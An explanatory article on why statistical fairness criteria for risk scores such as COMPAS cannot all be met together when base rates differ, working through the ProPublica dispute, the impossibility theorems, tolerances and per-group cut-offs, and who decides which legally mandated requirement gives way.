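# When legally required constraints cannot all be met, and who decides which gives way

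## What does it mean for legal requirements to be impossible to meet together?

A *mandated requirement* is a condition that a statute, constitution, regulation, court order or binding political decision imposes on how people or institutions decide things. Usually a decision-maker can satisfy every requirement that applies. Sometimes no available decision satisfies them all, so at least one has to give way, and somebody or something determines which. The best-studied case comes from statistical prediction, where several reasonable standards of fairness between groups are incompatible. It became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over software used in American criminal courts.

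### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score from a company then called Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software returns a number from 1 to 10 for their risk of offending again. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release and whom to detain before trial.

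The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of those who were white had received a low score, compared with 28% of those who were Black.

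Northpointe answered that the test was racially neutral because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group. ProPublica's own numbers confirm that the rates were similar. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reanalysed a somewhat smaller sample from the same data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016) and found that the rates were also similar at individual scores. Among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

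Both sides were right. They had computed different fractions from the same table, which looks like this in ProPublica's counts:

| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 |
| Black defendants, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 |
| White defendants, reoffended | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica divided by the row totals. The *false positive rate* is the share of people for whom the outcome did not occur whom the tool predicted to have it, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants. The *false negative rate* is the share of people for whom the outcome did occur whom the tool predicted not to have it, which was 532 out of 1,901 for the same group. A tool has *error-rate balance*, also called equalized odds or separation, if both rates are equal across groups, which is clearly not true of COMPAS.

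Northpointe's answer depends on a proportion within a column. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, 1,369 reoffended. If that proportion is the same in each group, the tool has *predictive parity*. *Calibration* applies to each score rather than just the label, and requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. Comparing defendants who scored seven tests calibration. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the groups may have different distributions of scores above it.

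The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. By the table's figures, it is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. *Demographic parity* means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. If a low score counts as favourable, COMPAS fails this as well, since 41% of Black and 65% of white defendants got one. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside as hard to justify for predicting reoffending, but allows that law or regulation may require it in hiring or admissions.

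*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with a corrected figure of 36.2%. The error also affects the predictive values, so the 63% and 59% are presumably too high. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its charge.

Discrimination law uses terms that do not correspond exactly to the ideas above. *Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. ProPublica's complaint is closer to disparate impact, because the tool does not take race as an input. But Chouldechova uses that phrase for any penalty policy with an unintended, disproportionate adverse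 effect on a group, whether or not the policy is justified, so a tool can have a disparate impact in her sense and still be lawful.

### Requirements as limits on the available decisions

For the purpose of finding conflicts, a requirement is a condition that rules out some decisions. Requirements are compatible if at least one available decision meets all of them. If none does, they are *jointly unsatisfiable*, even though each may allow many decisions on its own.

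*Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction*, by Dev Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, gives the example of a car buyer who wants a roof rack and leather seats, and wants to spend no more than 3,000 on optional extras. The rack costs 500 and the seats cost 2,600. Either one alone fits the budget, but together they cost 3,100, so the buyer can have both only by overspending. The buyer can satisfy any two of the three wishes, but not all three.

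Such a trio is a *minimal conflicting set*, meaning that its requirements cannot all be met together, but the rest can be met if any one is removed. In *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, Liffiton and Sakallah formally define it as a set *U* of constraints that has no solution, but has one when any single constraint *C* is removed.

The buyer can spend more, skip the rack, or take cloth seats, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which. A buyer who says "the budget ruled out the leather" leaves out that the rack mattered more to them. Likewise, an official who says that one statute made it impossible to comply with another leaves out that they gave the first statute priority.

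*Relaxation* means dropping or loosening a requirement so that some solution exists. Loosening is often enough. If the buyer will overlook an excess of 100, all the requirements can be met. That 100 is a *tolerance*, the largest violation that still counts as compliance. In ProPublica's table, for example, COMPAS satisfies predictive parity only if a gap of four percentage points is treated as no gap. Whoever sets the tolerance can sometimes create or remove a conflict without changing the requirements.

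A *priority order* is a ranking of requirements that says which yields to which. If the budget ranks first, the rack second and the leather third, the leather requirement yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives two reasons to doubt that rankings can settle conflicts in ethics. First, it is seldom plausible that one rule should always override another. Preventing harm usually outweighs keeping a promise, but not when the harm is trivial and the promise important. Second, a ranking doesn't help when the conflict comes from a single rule, as when a rescuer can save either of two drowning people but not both. The second problem also arises in law, where one statute may entitle two people to the same thing when there is only enough for one.

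Real systems can also contain several conflicts at once. In the fuller version of the car example, the buyer also wants a convertible, which cannot carry a roof rack and costs another 500. Giving up the rack now resolves one conflict but leaves another, because the convertible and the leather seats alone exceed the budget. Liffiton and Sakallah compare finding one minimal conflicting set to pointing at a single hole to explain why a sieve does not hold water. A court that strikes down one provision may likewise leave an agency still unable to meet all the remaining requirements.

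The buyer cannot change the fact that convertibles cannot carry roof racks. Dev Gupta and colleagues call such fixed conditions background constraints. In risk prediction, the base rates are background constraints. Chouldechova treats them as one more constraint on the table of outcomes, which the tool's designer cannot directly control.

### Four situations that look alike

Lawyers and engineers use the word "impossible" for at least four different things, and the remedies differ.

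Some requirements contradict each other whatever the circumstances. The philosopher Ruth Marcus, whose test the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, counts a set of rules as consistent if in some possible world people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963) contains a hypothetical that comes close to failing this test. If federal rules forbade the picking and marketing of any avocado with more than 7% oil, while California excluded any avocado with less than 8%, no avocado could satisfy both. The rules would still conflict only for growers who sell in California, since a grower who sells only elsewhere can obey both. The Court allows for this by describing compliance as impossible "for one engaged in interstate commerce". American constitutional law already ranks federal law above state law, and the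 Court held that in such a case state law gives way without any inquiry into what Congress intended.

More often the rules are consistent, but the facts make it impossible to meet them all. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. Lawyers could always do both if clients never lied under oath. The COMPAS conflict is of this sort. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibration and two conditions closely related to equal error rates can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect, neither of which was true in Broward County.

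Because the conflict arises from the facts, it matters whether those facts can change and whether they have been measured properly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that the data record rearrests rather than crimes, and that the police may arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. In that case, some of the gap in base rates reflects policing. A tool designed to predict rearrest would still face the conflict, but lawmakers could address the policing or the data instead of changing the fairness criteria.

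Some requirements can be met together, but doing so is expensive. The actual avocado rules were like this. The federal rules set the earliest picking dates, and Florida growers could probably have reached California's 8% by leaving the fruit on the tree longer, so the Court found no inevitable collision. It sent back for a new trial the separate question of whether California's rule placed too heavy a burden on interstate commerce.

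Pretrial detention is a harder example. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) looked for the detention rule that best balances preventing violent crime against the costs of detention, while keeping false positive rates equal across races. That rule generally needs a different threshold for each race. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. This protects public safety less than a single threshold would. It also looks much like disparate treatment, so a decision-maker who meets one requirement this way may breach another. Releasing every defendant would balance error rates perfectly, because both groups would have a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100%. People who call error-rate balance impossible in a case like this usually have a further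 requirement in mind, an unwritten limit on how much public safety can be lost.

Lastly, a text can be so vague that it conflicts with another requirement, or with itself, only on some readings. Suppose a statute requires risk scores to be "free of racial bias". *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven statistical criteria that might define such a phrase. COMPAS roughly satisfies the statute if the phrase means calibration but violates it if the phrase means error-rate balance. If the phrase means both, no imperfect tool can comply while base rates differ. The paper argues that none of the eleven criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness, because a manifestly fair and optimal predictor can violate all the others even when base rates are equal. A court that accepted this argument could remove the conflict by interpretation, without anyone having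 to admit that a requirement had been relaxed. But the argument is mainly about predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and the paper grants that unequal error rates may still be evidence of bias, so a statute about whom to jail could reasonably require more than calibration.

### The candidates for making the choice

When the requirements really cannot all be met, the choice of which one gives way can fall to optimization software, which returns a compromise that depends on its settings. It can also fall to the engineers who choose those settings, the organisations that employ them, courts, legislatures, or the executive branch (the officials and agencies that carry out the law).

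Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, was the first to choose which kind of fairness the score would meet. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the company said that it had designed the score to be equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. This raised the share of correct predictions for Black defendants from 63% to 69% and left it at 59% for white defendants. The Wisconsin Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Broward County officials, who could have stopped using the scores or interpreted them differently, told ProPublica that they had changed nothing.

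## Why can the main fairness criteria not all hold at once?

Predictive parity and error-rate balance both compare fractions of the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. When base rates differ between groups, those counts cannot vary freely enough to satisfy both criteria. Chouldechova proved this with one equation that can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic.

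### An equation for any table of outcomes

In a group of N people with base rate p, Np people will have the outcome and N(1 − p) will not. A tool flags the people it predicts will have the outcome. If its false negative rate is FNR, it correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) people.

Predictive parity equalizes the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. If the PPV is 0.7, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so the tool wrongly flags Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who will not have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

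FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The derivation assumes only that at least one of the tool's flags is correct, so it holds however the tool works. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, they differ only in p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. If their base rates differ, their odds do too, and their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, the base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B, and a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups.

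| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outcome occurs | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Group A, outcome does not occur | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Group B, outcome occurs | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Group B, outcome does not occur | 60 | 740 | 800 |

In group A, the tool flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. The group has 500 harmless people, so the false positive rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. In group B, the tool flags 200 people, 60 of them wrongly. That group has 800 harmless people, so the rate is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. A flag is correct 70% of the time in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. The whole difference comes from the odds of the outcome, which are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B.

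Chouldechova also worked out how this affects penalties. If flagged people get the longer of two sentences and everyone else gets the shorter, the gap in average sentence between harmless people in the two groups is the difference between the sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds 100 days in jail, harmless people would serve an average of 30 extra days in group A and 7.5 in group B.

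One exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. It has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever the base rates, and it can still miss 30% of the people who have the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual summary, that the criteria can all hold only if base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. Strictly, that is true only if the criteria also require unflagged people to be equally likely to have the outcome in each group. With this tool, 23% of the unflagged people in group A would have the outcome, against 7% in group B. Nobody has such a tool for predicting crime, so the exception matters little in practice.

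### What each way out costs

If base rates differ and the tool makes some wrong flags, equal PPV, equal FPR and equal FNR cannot all hold. They form a minimal conflicting set, because a designer can in principle have any two of them. The table above shows the result of giving up equal FPR.

A designer could instead give up equal false negative rates. Keeping the PPV at 0.7 and lowering group A's false positive rate to 7.5% would raise its false negative rate to 82.5%. Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% at the same PPV is impossible, because even a tool that caught everyone in group B who has the outcome would reach only 10.7%. With the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that matching false positive rates in this way would require a false negative rate of around 70% for Black defendants.

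The remaining option is to give up equal PPV. If the tool still has a false negative rate of 30% in each group but wrongly flags 240 people in group B instead of 60, both groups also have a false positive rate of 30%. A flag is right 70% of the time in group A and 37% of the time in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in at least some cases. The loss is often smaller than in this example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* constructs a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, then equalizes error rates by giving each group its own cut-off. PPV in the group with the lower base rate falls from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.9%.

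Adding more criteria creates more conflicts. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) considers how harsh a tool is towards a group, measured as the ratio of people flagged to people who have the outcome. If base rates differ and the tool makes both kinds of error, equal error rates guarantee unequal harshness. COMPAS was harsher towards Black defendants. It gave a medium or high score to more Black defendants than went on to reoffend, and to fewer white defendants than went on to reoffend. The tool is equally harsh towards groups A and B, since it flags exactly as many people in each as have the outcome, but their false positive rates differ.

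### The proof for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the same problem arises when a tool reports a probability instead of a flag, even though there is no cut-off to argue about. Their theorem is about calibration and two balance conditions, which replace equal false negative and false positive rates. The balance conditions require the average score to be the same in each group among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not.

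The proof starts from calibration. If 500 people in a group have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 350, and calibration requires that 350 of them have the outcome. The same is true at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate.

Now let x be the average score of people who do not have the outcome and y the average score of people who do. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. A group's average score is (1 − p)x + py, which calibration has just shown to be p. So for each group

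(1 − p)x + py = p

For group A, where p is 0.5, this simplifies to x + y = 1. For group B, where p is 0.2, it simplifies to 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone who will not have the outcome must score 0 and everyone who will must score 1, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and no longer force perfect prediction. One solution is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which is fair by these standards but doesn't help a court distinguish one person from another. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a more informative solution may not exist. If people with identical records must get identical scores, even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

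The tool in the theorem already has the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of recorded characteristics, which may include race. Better statistics on the same characteristics would not resolve the conflict, and neither would adding or removing race as an input. New information could help only by bringing the predictions closer to certainty.

Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if each condition holds to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or people who have the outcome receive an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Here f(ε) is √ε multiplied by the larger of 1 and 3√ε + 3/4, and it shrinks to zero as ε does. For an error of 1% it is about 0.105. The base rates of groups A and B differ by 30 percentage points, so the groups could meet all the conditions to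 within 1% only if people who have the outcome scored at least 0.895 on average. At 5% the function is about 0.32, which is larger than the gap between the groups, so the theorem no longer excludes anything for them. But the theorem's bound is loose, and putting 5% errors directly into the two equations shows that average scores would still have to exceed 0.85.

These results constrain scores, which people can turn into decisions in different ways. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker to make decisions with equal error rates. This doesn't contradict either theorem. By Chouldechova's equation, those decisions would still lack predictive parity, except in the unusual case where no one is wrongly flagged.

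### Calibration with only one kind of error

Kleinberg and colleagues left open when calibration can coexist with just one of the balance conditions. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that it sometimes can, but usually with drawbacks that few people would accept.

To see the price, turn the flags in the running example into scores. Give everyone the observed frequency of the outcome among people in their group with the same label. That is 0.7 for flagged people in either group, 0.3 for unflagged people in group A and 0.075 for unflagged people in group B. The scores are calibrated, and their averages look like this:

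| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the outcome | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| People who do not | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Suppose the law requires only that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that nobody knows how to improve the predictions. Group B's average of 0.51 cannot rise, so group A's must fall from 0.58 to match it. Pleiss and colleagues lower it by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. They prove that no other method can equalize these averages and keep the scores calibrated with less error. In this example, the method would discard the individual scores of 84% of group A. It would also raise the average score of people in group A who do not have the outcome from 0.42 to 0.49, further from the 0.12 in group B.

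Requiring equal average scores for harmless people instead would not work. The highest average that any calibrated tool can give harmless people in group B is 0.2, the score they would get if the tool knew only their group, while group A's average is 0.42. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the average scores of non-reoffenders would have required making the predictions for white defendants worse than giving them all the white base rate.

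Their other two experiments went better. In census data on income, they could equalize false negatives between women and men, though the gap in false positives grew. In data on heart disease, they equalized a weighted sum of both errors between middle-aged and older adults with almost no loss of accuracy, because the original predictions nearly satisfied the requirement. If a second, different error constraint is added, only perfect predictions can meet all the requirements. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to compromise. That seems right for courts in particular, which would struggle to explain to defendants that a random draw had decided whether the judge saw their real score.

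### Demographic parity

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. The average of a calibrated score within each group equals that group's base rate, so the groups' average scores differ.

The conflict with error-rate balance takes one more step. A tool flags a share p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR of a group. If the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

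difference in share flagged = difference in base rates × (1 − FNR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires this to be zero. If the base rates differ, 1 − FNR must equal FPR, so the tool flags people who have the outcome at the same rate as people who do not, as a lottery would.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among applicants with long work experience, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of young applicants. Being flagged here means being preselected, which benefits applicants because the bank considers no one else. In each cell below, the first figure is for experienced applicants and the second for young ones.

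| | Selected among those who would repay | Selected among those who would not | Selected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria hold | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Only error-rate balance holds | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Only demographic parity holds | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |

The bank can satisfy both criteria only by picking applicants at random. Earlier work had established that the criteria conflict when base rates differ. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, add a way to show the trade-off graphically. They also warn that auditors often check only the selection rates in the last column, because they do not know who would have repaid. The bank in the bottom row would pass such an audit, even though, among applicants who would not repay, it selects young ones more than twice as often as experienced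 ones. The bank in the middle row would fail despite having equal error rates for the two groups.

### Checklists of criteria

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that they could not all hold at once. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) bring the criteria now used in machine learning into one framework. They prove that when base rates differ between groups, a score that satisfies demographic parity and error-rate balance at every cut-off contains no information about the outcome. Under the same condition, only a perfect score can combine error-rate balance with calibration, and no score can combine calibration with demographic parity.

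The paper's title refers to a different kind of result, named after Pokémon and its slogan, "gotta catch 'em all". The result concerns regulators who hope to certify a system as fair by testing it against a list of criteria. Many criteria amount to comparing the average of some quantity between two groups. Suppose everyone in one group is 40 years old, while half of the other group are 20 and half are 60. A test of average age detects no difference, but a test of the share of people under 30 does. Even with both tests on the list, one could construct two groups that pass both and differ in some third way.

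The theorem generalizes this. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the two groups' data as a vector (an arrow in a space with many dimensions) and each criterion as a direction in that space. A system passes a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to that direction. Even if a system passes every criterion on a finite list, any difference between the groups gives the arrow some length, so the system will fail a new criterion that points along the arrow.

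This result holds even when base rates are equal, so it is separate from the conflict between calibration and error rates. The undetected difference might be irrelevant to the decision, as the paper acknowledges. If the data can take only finitely many values, a long enough list does establish that the groups' data are the same. A legislature that cares about two or three particular disparities can test for those and ignore the theorem. The theorem matters more when a law requires a system to be free of bias in general and accepts a checklist as proof.

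Matsui Smola and Smola also address a popular remedy, which is to remove information about group membership from the data before anyone builds a tool on it. If base rates differ and the cleaned data look the same for both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, the data can no longer predict that outcome. Partly cleaned data can still predict it, but the paper shows that some disparity must then remain. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR, using the error rates of either group. In the version of the running example where both groups have error rates of 30%, that minimum is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. The tool selects 50% of one group and 38% of the other, so it is already as fair by this measure as its predictive power allows.

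Most of these theorems assume a yes-or-no outcome. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend the analysis to decisions with several categories, such as credit tiers, and find that demographic parity and error-rate balance can then coexist under very specific conditions. For example, patients might be low, medium or high priority, and two groups might differ only in how their urgent cases divide between medium and high. A tool that separates low-priority patients from the rest but cannot tell medium from high could still be useful, and it could satisfy both criteria because it does not detect the one difference between the groups.

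Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, argues that disparities would arise even if lawmakers settled on a single criterion. The paper's most convincing result concerns groups that are not equally predictable. In the running example, the tool is wrong about 30% of people in group A and 12% in group B. If no tool can do better than 30% for group A, equal overall error rates require the tool to be wrong about 30% of group B too. Than also claims that learning from limited data makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists, but the theorem offered for this is weaker than the claim. It shows that the ratio of the two groups' errors must average at least 1/4 in the worst case, which still allows a ratio of 1, or complete equality.

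### Human decision-makers

These conflicts arise whether people or software make the decisions. The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues use only counts of predictions and outcomes, which a judge's decisions also produce. For example, a judge who has never seen a risk score might detain 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. If 70% of the detained defendants in each group would have reoffended, and the judge releases 30% of the would-be reoffenders in each group, then the judge detains 30% of the harmless defendants in group A but only 7.5% of those in group B. Both Miconi and Kleinberg and colleagues state that their results apply to human decisions.

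The judge's table is harder to fill in because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges also rarely state probabilities, so there may be no scores to check for calibration. If a legislature bans risk scores, the conflict therefore remains and becomes harder to measure.

Differences in base rates don't explain every disparity, and Miconi warns against using the theorems as cover for real discrimination. Chouldechova's equation can help separate the part of a disparity that base rates explain from the rest. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the base rates in ProPublica's table would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. It was higher because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants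 only partly offset this.

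## Can the fairness conflict be avoided or made small?

The theorems rule out exact equality on all the main criteria when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A decision-maker could still try to avoid the conflict by accepting near-equality, denying that fairness requires meeting every criterion, or changing the facts that cause the conflict.

### Accepting near-equality

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a tool misses 30% of the people in each group who have the outcome. If 70% of its flags are correct in both groups, the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. If only 65% of its flags are correct in the second group, that group's false positive rate rises to about 25%. The groups then differ by no more than five percentage points on either criterion, so the tool complies with a law that tolerates gaps of that size. Its predictions are no better than before,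 and the ten-point gap on one criterion has become a gap of about five points on each.

This works less well when base rates are further apart. In the running example, where they are 50% and 20%, lowering group B's PPV from 70% to 65% raises its false positive rate only from 7.5% to 9.4%, while group A's stays at 30%. Closing the gaps this way would take a tolerance of about 15 points.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines how many more options a tolerance allows. It counts the combinations of error rates and PPVs, in whole percentage points, that are arithmetically possible for each pair of base rates. It finds 3,640 with no tolerance, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, it still finds many combinations for groups whose base rates differ by less than 20 points.

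The conflict is milder if the law requires equal overall accuracy instead of equal PPV. When two groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs only by the base-rate gap times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Bell and colleagues show that, for a tolerance g and a base-rate gap d of at least 2g, the share of possible error-rate combinations that can work is 4g/d − 4g²/d². With g at 5 points and d at 20, the share is 75%.

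They then used real data from Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American census survey. These provided 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimizer searched for a set of people to flag, with 30% of the flags wrong. Each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The lower limit resembles the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, although that rule compares selection rates.

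The optimizer succeeded in 15 pairings no matter how many people it had to flag, and in another 14 for some numbers but not others. It failed completely in three. Small differences in base rates can be harder to accommodate when the outcome is rare than large differences when it is common. One of the three failures was the Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students. In a task about commuting times, the optimizer could flag up to 55% of people, even though base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups.

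These results are less encouraging than they look because the optimizer used everyone's actual outcome to select whom to flag, and a court or bank never has that information when it decides. The experiment therefore shows that an acceptable set of people to flag exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a tool to find it.

The tolerance can also hide large disparities. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, yet acceptable selections existed when the optimizer flagged 5% to 10% of patients. Under Chouldechova's equation, a selection could pass by detecting 1% of women with diabetes and 11% of men with diabetes. The false negative rates would be 99% and 89%, which is within the permitted ratio, and the false positive rates and PPVs could be equal. But a man with diabetes would be 11 times as likely to be found as a woman with diabetes. This selection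 would fail if the same ratio applied to the share of patients with diabetes who were found instead of the share who were missed.

Tolerances in percentage points have a different weakness, because they can allow large relative differences. Bell and colleagues chose ratios because false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% differ by less than five points, even though one is twenty times the other. A small gap in points can also affect many people. In the example that opened this section, out of 10,000 harmless people in each group, the tool flags nearly 500 more in the first than in the second.

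#### The minimum disparity

For demographic parity and error-rate balance, the lower limit that Matsui Smola and Smola set on the combined gaps rises linearly with the tool's predictive signal, 1 − FNR − FPR. They also prove that decision rules can reach this limit. One way is to start with a rule that has equal error rates, pick a fraction of people at random, and give all of them the same decision regardless of their data. This shrinks the signal and the gap in selection rates in the same proportion. The line ends at the most informative rule with equal error rates, and any further signal requires unequal error rates. In their experiments on two income datasets and COMPAS, equal error rates reduced the signal available for the group that was easier to predict, but not for the harder group.

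Applying this limit to ProPublica's table gives a minimum total disparity of about 3.5 points for a tool with the predictive signal of COMPAS. COMPAS's total was about 45 points, the sum of a 24-point gap in the share of defendants flagged and a 21-point gap in the false positive rate. So the difference in base rates makes only a small part of the disparity on these two criteria unavoidable.

But reducing it would generally require a court to use a different cut-off for each race, and would worsen predictive parity. If error rates were equal and 65% of flags for Black defendants were correct, only about 53% of flags for white defendants would be. Matsui Smola and Smola compare unfairness to a budget that the designer must decide how to spend, and suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

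#### A test of separate cut-offs

Standard software can choose separate cut-offs for each group without retraining the model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one such program in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Two evaluations used the same law-school data, so there were seven independent sources. Narla imposed demographic parity and error-rate balance one at a time, so the evaluations test how reliably the software achieves a single criterion.

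When the gap in selection rates started above 20 percentage points, imposing demographic parity reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. In the law-school data, one model's gap fell from 35 points to 3. When the gap started below 5 points, imposing parity widened it in 3 of 4 cases. One agricultural-loan model's gap rose from 0.9 points to 3.1.

Most of the failures at the high end came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single prediction could greatly change the largest gap. Among groups of at least 30 people, the software reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining case also improved when Narla chose the cut-offs using data the model had not trained on.

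A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone is better off. One consumer-lending model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The software brought the ratio close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% defaulted. Narla notes that the software also changed which kind of accuracy it maximized, so the fairness constraint may not explain the whole increase.

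Narla treats a gap below 10 points as broadly acceptable, but describes this as a research convention, not a legal standard. By that convention, 9 of the 21 models still failed after the correction. The other 12 ended with gaps of at most 3.1 points, so the same 9 would fail under a 5-point limit, and 2 more would fail under a 2-point limit. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, after consulting stakeholders and experts. Otherwise a vendor could pick a tolerance that its product meets after seeing the results. If a statute requires "approximately equal" treatment without giving a number, the first person to test a system for compliance has to choose one.

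### Denying that fairness requires every criterion

The conflict would also disappear if most of the criteria were not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most are not in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an imaginary case with people, coins and rooms.

Everyone receives a coin at random, with a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. People then go at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads each label, reports the number as a risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins happen to fall as follows, and land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

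| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor is calibrated, but it violates all ten other criteria Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. This happens because Room B has more coins that are close to 50/50, and those are harder to predict. Nobody's room affects their score, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair, so the criteria it violates cannot be necessary for fairness. If calibration is the only criterion left, there is no other criterion for it to conflict with.

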